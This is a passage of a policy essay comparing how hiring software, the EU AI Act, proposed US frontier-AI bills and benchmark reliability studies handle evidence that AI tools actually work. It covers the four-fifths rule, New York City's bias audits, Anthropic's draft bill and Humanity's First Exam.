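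Criterion-related studies are the nearest equivalent of clinical validation. Both compare a score with what it is supposed to reveal, in people like those who will take the test. The guidelines generally accept a relationship that is statistically significant at the 5% level, which is not a high bar. A correlation of 0.3 between scores and performance would pass with about 44 employees, although it would explain only 9% of the variation in performance. But the guidelines rule out some substitutes for evidence that software suppliers like to offer, including advertising, testimonials and the number of other firms that use the test.

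These studies also cannot identify good applicants whom the program rejected, because an employer only learns how the people it hired performed. If a program turns away everyone with a two-year career break, the employer's records will not show that some of them would have done the job well.

Employers need this evidence mainly when a test puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Suppose a program passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is 70% of the men's, and federal enforcers generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then show that the program is valid or stop using it. If the program had passed 42 women, the ratio would be 84% and the employer would probably never have to show validity. Even an employer that chose by lottery, which predicts nothing, would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule in a large enough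 pool of applicants.

The doctrine therefore protects applicants from unfair tests much better than from useless ones. That made sense for a law against discrimination, but it lets a supplier sell a worthless screening tool for years if its errors fall evenly on every group.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to claims that depend on a practice's unequal effects. This is enforcement discretion, as with LDTs, but rejected applicants can still sue employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a case against Workday, which supplies screening software, to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, suppliers will have a stronger reason to validate their tools before sale.

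### New York City's bias audits

New York City went further than federal law by requiring employers to have evidence about an automated hiring tool before anyone complains. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

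But the New York audit only compares selection rates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require anyone to check whether high scorers do the job better. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The published figure might help someone sue under other laws, however. A laboratory under CLIA must at least show that its assay measures what it claims to measure, but the New York audit has no such requirement for hiring tools.

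Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, which applies only to tools that largely replace human judgment and lets employers decide whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might have no such tool, might have decided that a recruiter's final say exempts its tool, or might be ignoring the law.

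The city has done little to find out. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they never learn about.

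New York's law has the same flaw as the FDA's exemption for laboratories. The company decides whether it is covered, and the regulator has no list to check. If employers had been required to register every tool, including those they believed were outside the law, the researchers could have told the three explanations apart.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires proof before sale for "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and machinery.

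The provider, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and test it against measures chosen in advance. The training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system, and must reflect where and in what setting they will use it. This data requirement is closer to clinical validity than anything in CLIA. A company that trained a hiring program on Dutch office workers would have trouble justifying its use on Portuguese nurses.

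The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and it leaves the provider to decide what accuracy means. A hiring program could agree with past recruiters 95% of the time and still predict job performance poorly, much as a model can copy one radiologist's mistakes.

Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For hiring, credit and most other listed uses, the provider does this itself. It reviews its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. An outside body helps assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside review, such as many medical devices. The provider of a hiring system is therefore in a similar position to a laboratory that validates its own test, except that the provider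 must register the product, keep a file that authorities can demand and report serious incidents.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline. The amendment moved the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A major reason was that the technical standards providers were supposed to follow were not ready.

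### Postponement and enforcement discretion compared

A postponement by law has some clear advantages over the FDA's approach to LDTs. European legislators voted on it in public and set an end date, after which the duties begin unless someone acts. The FDA's exemption lasted until someone acted, which took almost fifty years. A European company planning a product for 2028 knows which rules to prepare for, while an American laboratory had to guess whether the agency would ever enforce the rules.

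One advantage of enforcement discretion for the public is that the regulator can still step in, as the FDA did with OvaSure in 2008. By contrast, until December 2027, a European authority that finds a hiring program with no evidence behind it cannot use the high-risk rules against the provider and has to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

The delay also affects which products will ever need proof. Under the Act, most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could avoid an assessment that a better program would need a month later. The amendment gave companies 16 more months to put systems on sale before the duties begin. The FDA made a similar concession to existing laboratory tests in 2024.

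Legislators can also postpone a fixed date. Companies that have not prepared by the autumn of 2027 will have a strong reason to ask for more time, and they can point out that legislators have already granted it once.

### Three American proposals on frontier AI

The United States has no federal law of this kind for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals in Congress to go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state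 laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form in December 2026 | Revised bill | Bill introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
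| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced models | No licence, but models must meet government standards |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, requiring developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. This is the closest to the FDA's premarket review, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

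The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) and put heavier duties on developers that spent more on AI. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it has little to do with what people use a model for, so a small program that rejects a million job applicants a year would fall far below it.

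All three proposals would require evidence from evaluations of what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators can measure that in a laboratory, but estimating how likely an attack would then be in the world is much harder. The harms that worry legislators most have happened rarely or never, so nobody can count them as a hospital counts heart attacks. The bills also focus on dangerous models, so a model could pass every test and still give poor legal advice.

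Who employs the evaluators will matter a great deal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued in comments on an earlier framework that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the government's ability to keep up with new models. It also suggested that with about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The FDA expected about 10,000 new LDTs a year, so its staffing problem was much larger. A government team could realistically examine a few dozen models, although it would have to compete for staff with the companies it was testing.

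### What developers object to

Developers have had little time to respond to the two newest proposals. The best guide to what a major developer would resist is a draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated in Congress before those proposals came out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

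Anthropic's draft includes outside evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine companies and their models periodically, and report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to report problems.

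FDA premarket approval keeps a device off the market if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's draft would reverse that burden of proof. The government would have to show danger, and the developer would win if the evidence were unclear. Since evidence about new models is usually uncertain, the burden of proof could decide more cases than the $1 billion threshold.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because officials who could block any model on suspicion might do so for political reasons, and a long delay would keep useful products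 from people who need them.

The other dispute is over state law. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on AI, and an earlier bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than several, but the three current proposals do not offer them that. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has the only Republican backer. Any bill that Congress does not pass before January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

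### A model with no single intended use

A laboratory test is for a particular condition and a hiring test is for a particular job, but a general-purpose model has no single population in which to validate it. The FDA's discussion paper raised this problem for medical chatbots, and it is worse for general-purpose models because people can use them for almost anything involving words and images.

Averages do not solve the problem. The table shows an invented model whose performance on each of three tasks is the same everywhere, and the results that two offices with different work would get from it.

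| Task | Correct answers | Share of the benchmark | Share of work at office A | Share of work at office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 99% | One-third | 80% | 10% |
| Summarising contracts | 90% | One-third | 15% | 20% |
| Reading charts | 70% | One-third | 5% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | | 86.3% | 96.2% | 76.9% |

The benchmark figure is wrong for both offices. Prevalence causes the same problem for blood tests. A doctor can look up the prevalence of a disease, but a model's developer may not know its customers' mix of tasks in advance, and the mix changes as people find new uses.

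Testing every use separately would be very expensive. For each use, 3,000 cases without a serious error would be enough to rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000. Two hundred uses would therefore take 600,000 cases, and the developer might have to repeat the work for the next version.

### Testing a model on the buyer's own work

Each customer can find out its own mix of tasks, which the developer may not know. A law firm could take 200 pieces of work that its staff finished last year, have a model do the same work, and ask partners to grade both versions without telling them which is which. Under the 1978 guidelines, such a test would have content validity because its tasks are samples of the actual job. A large firm could easily afford the test, and it would give the firm better evidence than a public leaderboard does.

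The result would hold only for that firm's work, and 200 pieces are too few to reveal rare errors. Having another model grade the work would make a larger test affordable, but that model might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

### Reliability on easy questions

Some uses are simple enough that a buyer will expect a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models meet that expectation, using 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote the questions in groups of four that set the same task with different names or layouts, and they asked each model every question six times.

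The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure.

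Part of that drop occurs because even rare errors add up over 16 tries. Astra got all 16 right 92.4% of the time, compared with the roughly 70% expected if its errors had fallen at random, because most of its errors were on questions that it got wrong nearly every time. This is better for a buyer than random error, since the buyer can find such questions by testing and give them to a person.

However, finding them takes more than one version of each question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together produced only 11. A developer who had tested only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task. Switching suppliers would not have helped much, since most of the models shared the weakness.

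Performance can also depend on the setting at which a customer runs the model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the consistency measure for mathematical and symbolic tasks at high reasoning effort, the setting that lets it work longest before answering, and 55.1% at low effort. A company that validated the model at high effort and then switched to low effort to save money would in effect be using a different product, much as a laboratory that modifies a kit has made a new test.

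The exam is harder for models than everyday work because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so it does not measure how often these models fail in ordinary use. Human raters, each working alone, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is below the best models. The researchers did not test whether people would be right 16 times in a row, which a firm choosing between a model and a clerk would also need to know.

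### Who could supply the proof

The AI Act addresses the problem of intended use by putting the duty to validate on whoever gives the model a purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document them and, for the most powerful models, to evaluate and reduce large-scale risks. Another company that adapts a general system to a high-risk purpose can become its legal provider and take on the duty to validate it. A start-up that builds a hiring product on a chatbot would then have to test the product on job applicants, a population it can define and study.

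Requiring proof before release works well when a company is building a product. It works much less well for an employer whose recruiters paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot. The employer may have given the system a high-risk purpose without noticing, and has neither the developer's documentation nor the staff to run a study. The developer could help by publishing results for common tasks, including repeated tries and different settings, and by giving notice when the model changes. The employer would still have to find out whether the applicants the chatbot recommends do the job well.
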